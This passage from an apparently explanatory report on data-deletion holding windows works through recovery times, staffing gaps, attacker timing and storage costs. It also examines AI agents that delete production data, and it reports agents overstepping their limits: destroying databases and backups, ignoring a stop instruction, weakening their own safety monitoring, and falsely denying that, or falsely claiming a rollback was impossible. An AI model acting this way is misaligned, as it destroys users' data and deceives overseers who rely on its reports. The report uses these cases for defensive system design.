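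The first customer reported a problem at 07:46, while the script was still running. Atlassian's monitoring didn't raise an alarm, because the script used a standard deletion procedure. The company started its major incident process at 08:17 and confirmed at 08:53 that the script was responsible. A one-day holding window would have been more than enough if engineers could have cancelled all the deletions together.

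Atlassian restored the first customers' sites on 8 April and the last on 18 April. It had backups, but each of its databases contains data from many customers, so engineers had to extract the deleted sites' records without affecting anyone else. They had a procedure for restoring a single site but not for hundreds.

Atlassian's first restoration method created a new site to replace each deleted one. The new sites had new identifiers, so engineers had to replace the old identifiers throughout Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps. This method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch of sites, and restoring every customer would have taken three weeks.

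On 9 April, engineers proposed keeping the old identifiers, which reduced the procedure to 30-odd steps and the time to about 12 hours a site. They restored 112 sites with the original method between 5 and 14 April, and the other 771 with the new one between 14 and 17 April.

Atlassian's response team worked around the clock throughout the incident, and more than 450 support engineers worked in shifts to check the restored sites. A larger team would probably not have helped much at the start, when nobody had a fast way to restore the sites.

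Atlassian also had trouble finding the owners. The script had deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, and most affected customers couldn't use the online support form because it required a valid site address. Atlassian took days to assemble a reliable list of contacts from billing systems, earlier support requests and other sources. It then planned to back up these contacts outside the product. Any organisation that intends to ask owners about suspicious deletions also needs to back up their contact details outside the product.

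Atlassian kept its backups for 30 days, long enough even for the three-week plan. If it had kept them for 14 days, they would have expired before that plan was complete, unless somebody had prevented it. In November, Atlassian (2022) announced a forthcoming control called Site Delayed Deletion and said it had reduced the number of services that could delete sites.

### How long responses take

Published incident data suggests that response times, like detection times, have a long tail. In *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021), Davidovič argued that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions. The study used data from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to slides from a USENIX conference. *Measuring Incident Duration* reports that at the company with 350 incidents, half ended within 67 minutes and 95 percent within 528 minutes, or nearly nine hours.

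If these durations are lognormal, σ is about 1.25, and 99 percent of incidents end within 21 hours. A team with this record might reasonably allow one day for R.

But a curve based on the median and the 95th percentile can badly underestimate the longest cases. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analysed 591 incidents from 2025 on the status page of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Most were brief, but the longest lasted about 18 days. If Cloudflare's incidents followed the curve above, the chance that any of the 591 would last that long would be less than one in a thousand.

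The comparison is rough, because these are different companies and the 18-day incident was a minor compatibility problem. The analysis also left out billing problems, one of which had taken 223 days. But other data suggest the same thing. The VOID, a public database of incident reports, contained over 1,800 reports from nearly 600 organisations when InfoQ described it, and 53 percent of the incidents had ended within two hours. In 2022, the VOID's researchers found that incident durations looked lognormal at some organisations but not at others.

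The median and the tail can also change separately. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) compared recent failures of web and cloud services with older records. The median failure was no shorter than about 20 years earlier, but the 95th percentile was four to ten times shorter. An organisation that tracked only its median would have missed this improvement.

It is hard to tell from incident records whether responders have become faster. *Measuring Incident Duration* simulated a company comparing 100 incidents from before a change with 100 from after it. The comparison detected a 10 percent improvement in response speed in only about 8 percent of trials, and a halving of response times in about 97 percent. Few organisations have even 100 wrong deletions to compare, which is another reason to time recovery drills.

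All these figures describe outages, not deletions. The duration of an outage may include the time to notice it, so using it as R and then adding D would count some time twice. On the other hand, a missing folder may not get the urgent attention that outages usually do.

Surfing Complexity suggests that an incident can last 20 minutes or four hours depending on whether someone with the right knowledge happens to be around. That person is usually not around at night or on holidays.

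### Hours when nobody is at work

A *staffing gap* is a stretch of hours when nobody able to notice or cancel a deletion is at work. It can delay detection as well as response. On 13 July 2020, the code-hosting service GitHub started investigating a failure at 04:06 UTC. According to Talluri and colleagues, no users had reported it yet because it was early morning in Europe and late evening in the United States. The reports came as people started work. If GitHub had relied on users to notice the failure, it would have started investigating hours later.

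An office that closes at 18:00 on Friday and opens at 09:00 on Monday is closed for 63 hours. A Monday holiday makes it 87 hours. If the office closes at 17:00 on Thursday 24 December 2026 and opens at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, it is closed for 256 hours, or 10 days and 16 hours. The table shows how much of a holding window is left when staff return if someone deletes the data just after the office closes.

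| Staffing gap | Length | Left of a 48-hour window | Left of a 7-day window | Left of a 14-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeknight | 15 hours | 33 hours | 153 hours | 321 hours |
| Weekend | 63 hours | None | 105 hours | 273 hours |
| Weekend and Monday holiday | 87 hours | None | 81 hours | 249 hours |
| 24 December to 4 January | 256 hours | None | None | 80 hours |

A 48-hour window like Railway's can end on a Sunday evening. If noticing and cancelling a deletion takes four working hours in total, the window is too short for anything deleted between 14:00 on Friday and 13:00 on Saturday. Those 23 hours are 14 percent of the week, so the window can't cover 95 percent of deletions made at random times. If people make mistakes only during office hours, the window is too short for four of the 45 office hours in a week, or 9 percent, which is still above the 5 percent limit.

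A seven-day window is long enough for an ordinary weekend but not for the Christmas break. Anything deleted between 17:00 on 24 December and 09:00 on 28 December will be gone before the staff return. These 88 hours are only 1 percent of the year, so they hardly affect the share of randomly timed mistakes that the window covers. An organisation could fail to recover anything deleted in those hours and still reach its 95 percent target. Its past incidents may well include none from the break.

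That 1 percent matters much more when an attacker can choose when to delete the data. If the attacker knows when the office is closed, a seven-day window could pass with nobody on duty. A percentile of D + R is therefore a reasonable guide for accidents, but for attackers the window should be at least as long as the longest staffing gap plus the time needed to notice and respond afterwards.

One person's holiday can create a longer gap than an office closure. If the only person who would notice a missing folder leaves at 18:00 on Friday and takes two weeks off, they return after 399 hours, or 16 days and 15 hours. A 14-day window would have ended by then. Naming a deputy who receives the same alerts closes this gap only if the deputy would recognise that the deletion was wrong.

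### When attackers strike

In Sophos's cases, attackers deployed 88.1 percent of ransomware outside business hours, which Sophos defines as 08:00 to 18:00 on weekdays in the victim's local time. Part of that share is expected, because 70 percent of the week falls outside business hours. Per hour, ransomware deployment was about three times as likely outside business hours as during them. Data theft, with 78.9 percent of cases outside business hours, was 1.6 times as likely.

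Sophos also found that out-of-hours ransomware was spread almost evenly over the days of the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. If all ransomware was spread evenly, 29 percent of it came at weekends. For the out-of-hours total to reach 88.1 percent, about 83 percent of weekday attacks must then have come outside business hours, compared with the 58 percent expected by chance. This suggests that attackers prefer nights but not particularly weekends.

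The start times of 321 attacks between January 2023 and October 2025 fit this explanation. Sophos found that 37.1 percent began between 23:00 and 03:00, which is one-sixth of the day. Elsewhere, Sophos writes that ransomware groups deliberately target major holidays, nights and weekends, but the attacks were spread evenly over the week, which doesn't support the claim about weekends.

A survey by the security company Semperis seems to contradict Sophos's finding. In Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), 52 percent of respondents who had been targets of ransomware said the attack came on a weekend or holiday, with shares ranging from 41 percent in Canada to 59 percent in Singapore. Weekends and ten public holidays make up about 31 percent of the year, so 52 percent would mean that attackers clearly preferred those days if each answer described one randomly chosen attack.

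But some respondents may have had several attacks in mind. In Semperis's 2026 survey, 69 percent of ransomware victims had suffered more than one successful attack in the previous year, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. Suppose each attack has a 31 percent chance of coming on a weekend or holiday, and a victim of two attacks answers yes if either one did. The chance of a yes is then

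1 − 0.69² = 52 percent

with no preference at all. The exact match is a coincidence, since some victims suffered one attack and others more than two. It is also unclear whether respondents answered this way. Semperis's report presents the 52 percent as a share of attacks, while its press release, Semperis (2025), presents it as a share of surveyed organisations.

The two companies also date attacks differently. Sophos's investigators work from technical evidence, while Semperis's survey respondents rely on memory and may count an attack late on Friday as a weekend attack. Sophos's data is therefore better evidence of which days of the week attacks happen on. Neither source shows whether attackers prefer public holidays, because Sophos doesn't report holidays separately and Semperis combines them with weekends. Neither measures when attackers delete data.

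Attackers can benefit from reduced staffing on weekends even if they don't prefer to attack then. The Semperis survey covered 1,500 IT and security professionals, according to IAPP's *Thought for the week*. Among organisations with a security operations centre, the team that monitors for attacks, 78 percent cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6 percent left it empty. The most common reason was employees' work-life balance, at 62 percent, while 47 percent said the business was closed and 29 percent hadn't expected an attack.

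### Closing the gap

An organisation can change how it counts the window, change when the window ends, or have somebody on duty all the time. The table compares these options for an office that is normally open from 09:00 to 18:00 on weekdays. It gives the purge time for a 48-hour window that starts at 18:00 on a Friday, and for a seven-day window that starts at 17:00 on 24 December 2026. The hours in brackets are the staffed hours before the purge.

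| Method | 48-hour window from Friday evening | 7-day window from 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock | Sunday 18:00 (0) | 31 December 17:00 (0) |
| Count only staffed hours | Tuesday 18:00 (18) | 8 January 18:00 (45) |
| Move expiry to 13:00 on a working day | Monday 13:00 (4) | 4 January 13:00 (4) |
| Pause expiry over holidays | Sunday 18:00 (0) | 11 January 09:00 (45) |
| Round-the-clock cover | Sunday 18:00 (48) | 31 December 17:00 (168) |

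Counting only staffed hours turns a 48-hour window into two working days and a seven-day window into five. Staff get the same amount of working time whenever the deletion happens, but the organisation can't promise to destroy data after a fixed number of calendar days, and it has to store some data for longer.

This method also depends on an accurate calendar. A cloud provider may have customers in dozens of countries and not know when each of them is at work. Even a correct calendar can be misleading if it counts an hour as staffed when three-quarters of the team are away. An intruder who can edit the calendar can also shorten the window by marking a holiday as a working day.

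Moving the expiry is cheaper. If a window would end outside 13:00 to 18:00 on a working day, the system postpones the purge until the next 13:00 on a working day. This adds about 18 hours on average if expiry times are spread evenly over an ordinary week. Staff then have at least one morning at work before any purge, and engineers are there if the purge goes wrong.

Many engineering teams seem to follow a similar rule for software releases. Talluri and colleagues found that current web and cloud services fail less often at weekends than on weekdays, and they suspect this is because companies avoid releasing new versions near the weekend.

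One morning may not be long enough, though. On an ordinary Monday, everything due to expire since Friday evening reaches its deadline at 13:00. On 4 January, people have one morning to check all the purges postponed since 24 December, while also catching up on email. The method works well when an alarm has already identified the suspicious deletions, but it helps little with a missing file that nobody will open until later in the week.

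Pausing expiry over a holiday avoids this rush, because each item keeps the time it had left when the pause began. However, the pause temporarily increases storage use. An organisation that deletes data at a steady rate and has a seven-day window normally holds seven days' worth of deleted data. By the end of a 256-hour pause, it holds nearly 18 days' worth, about two and a half times as much.

A holiday pause doesn't help on an ordinary weekend, as the table shows. It can also fail if an intruder ends it or somebody forgets to start it. If nobody remembers to end it, the organisation keeps data it promised to destroy. A system that starts and ends the pause automatically on preset dates prevents both oversights, but the dates still have to be right.

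Round-the-clock cover shortens the response time without changing the purge date. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and illness. Having people on call at home costs less, but an alert at night has to wake them.

The person on duty also needs permission to hold a deletion. Otherwise the organisation pays someone to read an alert at 03:00 on Saturday and wait until Monday for a manager. They also need to know about the deletion. If the only sign of it is that an accountant can't open a spreadsheet, an engineer on duty on 27 December won't find out while the accountant is on holiday. Round-the-clock cover therefore works best with alarms that don't depend on someone using the data.

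After its outage, Atlassian planned to have substitutes available at all hours for every role in its incident communications, in case of sickness, holidays or unforeseen events.

A longer window works without a holiday calendar or a night shift. Fourteen days would leave 80 hours after the Christmas break, enough for most of the first working week. But it would keep twice as much deleted data in storage all year as a seven-day window, to cover a gap that occurs once a year. An organisation that knows its own holidays can avoid most of that extra storage by pausing deletion automatically during them. A provider with customers around the world would probably do better with the longer window, because it can't know when all of them are away.

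## Deletions by unsupervised AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by issuing its own commands, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car-rental firms. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into mismatched credentials, and it deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway to fix the problem. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

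The deletion happened on 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives that date, but a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday. Crane wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates that post to 25 April.

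Within ten minutes, Crane had written to Railway's chief executive and its head of solutions. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and on Saturday morning the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

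Detection took less than ten minutes and the response about three days. With an undo button, a holding window of an hour would probably have been enough. Railway had a 48-hour window, but only for deletions that people made in its dashboard. The agent had used Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms that the deletion took effect there at once.

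In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had already told the customer who lost a production volume on 13 April that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions. Someone who had tried the delete button and seen that they could undo it might reasonably have expected two days to reverse any deletion, but deletions by programs acting for them had no such window. If a service offers several ways to delete the same thing, the window to plan for is the shortest one.

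Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API, as a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. Unlike Crane, Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. If so, the misleading dashboard may account for part of the three days.

### What speed changes

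A holding window starts when the deletion is requested, however long it takes to carry out, so a deletion's speed alone is no reason to lengthen the window.

An agent can delete far more than a person before anyone steps in. If a colleague intervenes after ten minutes, a person deleting one volume every two minutes will have deleted five, while an agent could have deleted 500. Crane criticised Railway for having no rate limit or cooling-off period on destructive commands. A rate limit reduces the number of deletions before somebody steps in, and the holding window protects whatever the agent deleted before then.

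Responding also takes longer when an agent deletes more. Suppose an agent deletes 300 volumes in a minute, and a person needs 15 minutes to check and restore each one. The work would take 75 hours, and all 300 volumes have the same deadline. With a 48-hour window, one person working without a break would save 192. A single command that holds everything one agent deleted would avoid this, but it requires a log of which run made each deletion.

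An agent can also delete the backups in the same run as the data. If both have a 48-hour window, someone who notices on day five can recover neither. A 14-day window for backups would leave that person with a copy from shortly before the deletion. PocketOS had to use a backup that was three months old. As with an intruder, an organisation should rely only on the minimum window that the agent's account can't shorten.

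Abdelwahab writes that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Crane mentions a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files after its user had told it to stop. Since telling an agent to stop may not be enough, the response time has to include the time it takes to cut off the agent's access.

### How long an unattended run hides a deletion

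Crane noticed within minutes. If an agent works overnight or over a weekend, its owner may learn of a deletion only when someone reviews the finished work. Suppose a run lasts L hours, the agent deletes something t hours after the start, and g hours pass between the end of the run and the review. The detection time is then

D = (L − t) + g

plus however long the reviewer takes to find the deletion.

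For example, a 27-hour run starts at 17:00 on Friday, and the agent deletes a database at 19:00. The run ends 25 hours later, at 20:00 on Saturday, and nobody looks at it until 09:00 on Monday, after another 37 hours. The detection time is 62 hours, so a 48-hour window would have ended on Sunday evening, before anyone noticed the deletion.

The table shows the same deletion, made two hours into the run, for runs that start on other days and for a shorter run. Someone reviews each run at 09:00 on the first working day after it ends.

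| Run starts | Length | Run ends | Review | Detection time | Left of a 48-hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 17:00 | 8 hours | Tuesday 01:00 | Tuesday | 14 hours | 34 hours |
| Monday 17:00 | 27 hours | Tuesday 20:00 | Wednesday | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| Thursday 17:00 | 8 hours | Friday 01:00 | Friday | 14 hours | 34 hours |
| Thursday 17:00 | 27 hours | Friday 20:00 | Monday | 86 hours | None |
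| Friday 17:00 | 8 hours | Saturday 01:00 | Monday | 62 hours | None |
| Friday 17:00 | 27 hours | Saturday 20:00 | Monday | 62 hours | None |

For a run started on Friday, length makes no difference, because the review is on Monday either way. Length matters when it makes the run end after a working morning instead of before it. Thursday evening is the worst time in the table to start a long run, because the deletion happens a day earlier than on Friday but the review is no sooner.

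In the worst case, the agent deletes something at the start of its run and the run ends just as the office closes. Detection then takes the length of the run plus the whole staffing gap. For a 27-hour run and an ordinary 63-hour weekend, that is 90 hours. With another six hours to respond, the window has to be four days.

Long runs of this kind are plausible, but the best-known measure of agents' abilities, the time horizon, doesn't show how common they are. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the horizon measures a task's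 difficulty and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that is four times faster would finish a 27-hour task in about seven hours.

Kinniment and colleagues also found that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If run lengths grew at the same rate, today's seven-hour run would become a 27-hour run in a little over seven months. This is only a rough guide, because agents may well get faster too. Even so, a window that fits an organisation's current agent runs could soon be too short.

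The simplest way to shorten the wait is to report each deletion to someone on duty when it happens, instead of in a summary at the end. Another option is to start the window when the run ends. In the Friday example, a 48-hour window would then last until 20:00 on Monday, 11 hours after the review. This fails for the long Thursday run, whose window would end on Sunday. Starting the window at the review works on any day, but the system would keep data from unreviewed runs forever, so it needs an upper limit and a warning before that limit is reached.

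Published incidents are of little use for checking these calculations, because few of them give both the time of the deletion and the time of discovery. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show in 2026. The backup system had failed, and the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. The article gives no date for the deletion or its discovery, and the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. The PocketOS incident has usable times, but someone noticed that deletion within ten minutes, so it doesn't show how long discovery takes when an agent is left alone for a weekend.

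Ordinary automated processes can also delete data unobserved. In August 2026, a Railway customer returned to a project idle since about February and found both its volumes gone (santiago-restrepo, 2026, *Postgres and Redis volumes deleted from an active project*). According to an automated reply, the customer's subscription had lapsed some time after the May billing period, and the volumes were removed while the subscription was inactive. The loss may have gone unnoticed for as long as three months. If the deletion was equally likely to have happened on any day in those three months, a 48-hour window would have had about a 2 percent chance of still being open when the customer returned.

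### More deletions than people can check

Reviewing every run by Monday morning assumes that there is time to review them all. Suppose an organisation's agents delete N items a day and its staff can review r of them. Over time, the staff review a share of

r / N

however long the window is. With 5,000 deletions and 500 reviews a day, that is 10 percent. Extending the window from 7 days to 30 lengthens the queue, but 4,500 deletions a day still reach the purge without a review.

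A longer window does help with a burst of deletions. If agents delete 5,000 items on one day and none on the next nine, staff who review 500 a day can get through all of them in ten days. A seven-day window would end with 1,500 items still unreviewed.

If the overload is permanent, reviewers who start with the oldest deletion fall further behind every day. With a 30-day window and the numbers above, after about 33 days they see only deletions on the last day of their window, when hardly any time is left to respond. Starting with the newest deletion covers the same 10 percent of deletions but leaves almost the whole window to respond.

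If reviewers check 10 percent of deletions, people will still notice some of the wrong ones among the other 90 percent when they next need the data. In the earlier example, a 30-day window with a two-day response caught 61 percent of deletions of items that people use at random about once a month. Reviewing 10 percent raises that only to 64 percent, assuming that reviewers recognise 90 percent of the wrong deletions they see and that whether a deletion is reviewed doesn't depend on when people next use the item.

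OpenAI's experience suggests that agents' work can quickly outgrow the time people have to check it. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (OpenAI, 2026). The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a later figure of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI is an extreme case, and none of these figures count deletions.

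An organisation could require a person's approval before each risky action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied such a rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing benchmark tasks. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. Many of those requests would have been for actions other than deletions. But an agent that asks for permission at 19:00 on Friday may have to wait until Monday, which defeats the purpose of leaving it to work over the weekend. Soft deletion lets the agent continue while people can still reverse the deletion.

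Reviewers can save time by checking deletions in groups, one for each run. Suppose the 5,000 deletions come from 200 runs, and a reviewer can check a whole run in the time two single deletions would take. Checking all of them then takes as long as 400 single reviews, so time for 500 is enough. Grouping works well when the whole group is wrong. At Atlassian, a reviewer who looked at the list could have seen that the script was deleting customers' sites instead of an app. But if an agent deletes 24 temporary files and one contract, a reviewer could miss the contract because the group as a whole looks fine.

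**Sampling.** If reviewers check a random 500 of the 5,000 deletions and recognise any wrong ones they see, their chance of finding at least one of k wrong deletions is about 1 − 0.9^k. The chance is 10 percent for a single wrong deletion, 65 percent for ten and more than 99 percent for 50. Like Dropbox's sample of new blocks, this sample is likely to catch an agent that keeps making the same mistake but to miss a single lost database. Once reviewers find one wrong deletion, they also have to search for others, so the deletion delay must leave time for that search.

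**Automated review.** A second model can check every deletion and pass the suspicious ones to people. If it flags 90 percent of the wrong deletions and 5 percent of the correct ones, it produces about 250 false alarms a day, which the staff can handle. If the staff then recognise 90 percent of the wrong deletions it flags, review catches 81 percent of all wrong deletions, up from 9 percent without the model. If the model missed 31 to 44 percent of the wrong deletions, as Canale's did with network attacks, review would still catch 50 to 62 percent.

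These estimates assume that the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes. If the agent mistook a production database for a test one because of a misleading name, a reviewer that sees only the name may well make the same mistake.

Automated review before each action can also hinder the agent's work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that rejected any action it classified as unsafe. On engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this review than without it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about the same either way. If the review happens during the holding window instead, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the run.

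### When the agent's own report is wrong

Reviewers often start with the agent's account of its work, which can be wrong about whether the agent deleted something or whether the deletion can be undone.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have known about the deletion quickly but not tried to reverse it before it became permanent.

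An agent's false denial can delay the detection of a deletion. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened its own safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. This wasn't a deletion of data, but an agent could also falsely deny deleting a folder. If a reviewer accepts the denial on Monday and nobody needs the folder for three weeks, the detection time is three weeks rather than one weekend.

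Agents also report success when their work contains mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that apparently finished assignments can need substantial human correction. The error rate probably depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring model training, but only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code to run models for users.

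Some agents report their mistakes. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, destroyed the database, and reported this itself. The backups restored only part of the data. A prompt and honest report shortens the time to detection, but it can't bring back data that the system has already purged.

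Suppose agents correctly report 80 percent of their wrong deletions, reviewers read every report in time, and the other 20 percent are noticed only when someone tries to use the deleted item. In the earlier example of items used monthly and a 30-day window, coverage would be 92 percent. If the window is 48 hours and the agents run over a weekend, reviewers may read even the correct reports too late.

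It is safer to base the review on the storage system's own log of deletions and purge dates, which the agent shouldn't be able to edit. If the agent says recovery is impossible, someone should try to recover the data or ask the provider before the purge date. On-screen information can also be misleading, as Abdelwahab's explanation of the PocketOS backups suggests.

### Undo tools for agents

Several research groups have built ways for agents to reverse their own mistakes. Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, saves the agent's working folder and the contents of its memory at every decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it goes back to an earlier point of its choice, with a note on what went wrong. Going back restores files the agent deleted after that point. On 82 engineering tasks, agents with this ability succeeded more often than agents that carried on from their mistakes,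 started again from the beginning or had each action reviewed.

An agent that can undo its own actions during a run can reduce both detection and response times to minutes. But it has to recognise that something is wrong, and the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume to fix a problem. AgentRewind also covers only the working folder and can't undo calls to outside services, so it would not have restored a volume at Railway.

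Other systems prepare the undo in advance. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs those actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has taken, and a separate "Undo Agent" reverses them. POLAR itself looks for a sequence of actions that would undo a command before the agent issues it, and rejects the command if it is unlikely to be undoable.

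In classical planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state. Deleting a soft-deleted volume is reversible for only 48 hours, so a system that plans an undo also needs to know the deadline. Agents usually can't look it up. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets developers label their tools as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these labels don't include how long a tool keeps deleted data or who has the authority to restore it.

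If the deadline were available, software could check it before each deletion. The deletion may go ahead if

W ≥ (L − t) + g + R

where W is the window and R the response time. With a 48-hour window and a four-hour response, the 27-hour run that starts on Monday passes this test, because there are ten hours left at the review. The run that starts on Friday fails, and the software could postpone the deletion until Monday morning. L is an estimate while the run is still going, so a cautious version would use the longest run that the organisation allows.

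Waghmare and Sufi propose something similar for actions that depend on a saved copy. The organisation declares what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep it. If the system can't confirm beforehand that the copy exists, it applies the stricter rules for actions without one. The organisation still has to make the copies itself, and the experiments didn't test what happens when the retention period runs out.

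Restoring a file late can destroy newer work. In eight trials, someone edited a file after the agent had, and restoring the whole original file erased the later edit every time. Another method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change. It kept the later work in all four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a separate test with the version-control program Git, the documented way of undoing an agent's saved change removed a colleague's later one from the project history and left the agent's in place.

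The agent's memory can also be out of date after a restore. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that an agent's notes about its environment may no longer be true once someone restores that environment to an earlier state. For example, an agent with a note that a folder is gone might create an empty one in its place.

A long detection time therefore makes the response longer too, because more new work accumulates after the deletion. By the time Railway recovered the PocketOS database, PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup and had rebuilt many bookings by hand. Crane expected matching the customer accounts in that backup with the payment records to take weeks. The recovered database should have made this much easier, but somebody still had to combine it with what customers had entered since Friday.

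## What limits the length, and how existing delays measure up

The coverage formulas set no maximum delay, because a longer window never lowers the share of wrong deletions that people could catch in time. The limits come from the cost of storing the deleted data, any legal right the people it describes have to its destruction, and the risk that users who are kept waiting will find a way around the delay.

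### The storage bill

In *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, Noer and Roth (2024) calculate the cost of a holding window for Google Cloud's file storage as the window's length times the amount of data deleted times the storage price. In their example, a customer deletes 100,000 GB a month and pays $0.02 per GB per month. A seven-day window adds $459.96 to the monthly bill, an increase of 2.3 percent if the customer stores a million GB in total. By the same formula, a 30-day window would add about $1,970 and a 90-day window about $5,910, or 30 percent.

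The increase is much larger for short-lived data. If a program deletes a file after an hour, Google Cloud charges for that hour plus the seven-day window, so storing the file costs 169 times as much. In general, a window of W days multiplies the cost of storing a file by 1 + W/A, where A is the number of days the file is kept before deletion. Google's handbook therefore warns that a long lazy-deletion period is costly in systems with much short-lived data.

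Google Cloud advises customers to keep temporary files in separate storage buckets with soft deletion turned off. It also tells them to rename a file with the move command, because copying the file and deleting the original leaves them paying for both. Instaclustr, a database host, turned soft deletion off for all the Google buckets it creates for its service, saying customers were paying for protection they didn't need.

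Noer and Roth suggest turning off soft deletion in buckets where it raises the bill by more than some threshold, such as 20 percent. They also recommend asking how important the data is and whether another copy exists. Soft deletion keeps the old version of every overwritten file, so a company's accounts file that a program overwrites every hour would look as wasteful as a folder of temporary files. An organisation that considered only the bill could therefore remove protection from important data.

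### The length that costs least

The holding cost can be weighed directly against the data it saves. Suppose keeping one deleted item costs h a day, the chance that its deletion was wrong is q, and losing it for good would cost L. G(W) is the coverage of a window of W days. The expected cost of the deletion is then

hW + qL(1 − G(W))

The first term is the storage and the second is the expected loss from wrong deletions that nobody reverses in time. One more day of holding costs h and saves about qL × g(W), where g is the density of G, the share of wrong deletions that people would reverse on that extra day. The cost is lowest when the two are equal:

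g(W) = h / (qL)

Take h = $2, which pays for about 3,000 GB at Google Cloud's price, with q = 0.5 percent and L = $200,000. Then qL is $1,000, and the window should end when another day would rescue only 0.2 percent of wrong deletions. For the lognormal curve used earlier, with a median of one day and a 95th percentile of 30 days, the density is

g(W) = e^(−(ln W)² / (2σ²)) / (Wσ√(2π))

with σ = 2.07. At 27 days this comes to 0.0020, so the best window is about 27 days. It has a coverage of 94.5 percent and an expected cost of about $110, half of it for storage and half for losses. The cost changes slowly around this point. It is $129 for a 14-day window and $144 for a 60-day one, but $187 for seven days and $195 for 90.

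The table shows the best window for other values of q and L, with h still at $2 a day.

| Chance that the deletion is wrong | Loss of $20,000 | Loss of $200,000 | Loss of $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| 0.5% | 6.4 days | 27 days | 90 days |
| 2.5% | 18 days | 64 days | 191 days |

Only the ratio of qL to h matters, so a loss ten times as large has the same effect as storage at a tenth of the price. Either change lengthens the window from 27 days to 90.

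Few organisations know L to within a factor of ten, but guessing too high is cheaper than guessing too low. If the company in the example picks 27 days and the true loss is $2 million, the expected cost per deletion is $608, compared with $328 for a 90-day window. If the true loss is $20,000, the expected cost is $60 instead of $31.

L should include only the loss that the window would prevent. If a backup can replace most of the data, L is the cost of losing the rest and of the slower recovery. The formula minimises average cost, which is the wrong goal for a company that a single loss could bankrupt. Such a company should set a coverage target and accept the storage bill needed to meet it.

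### Personal data

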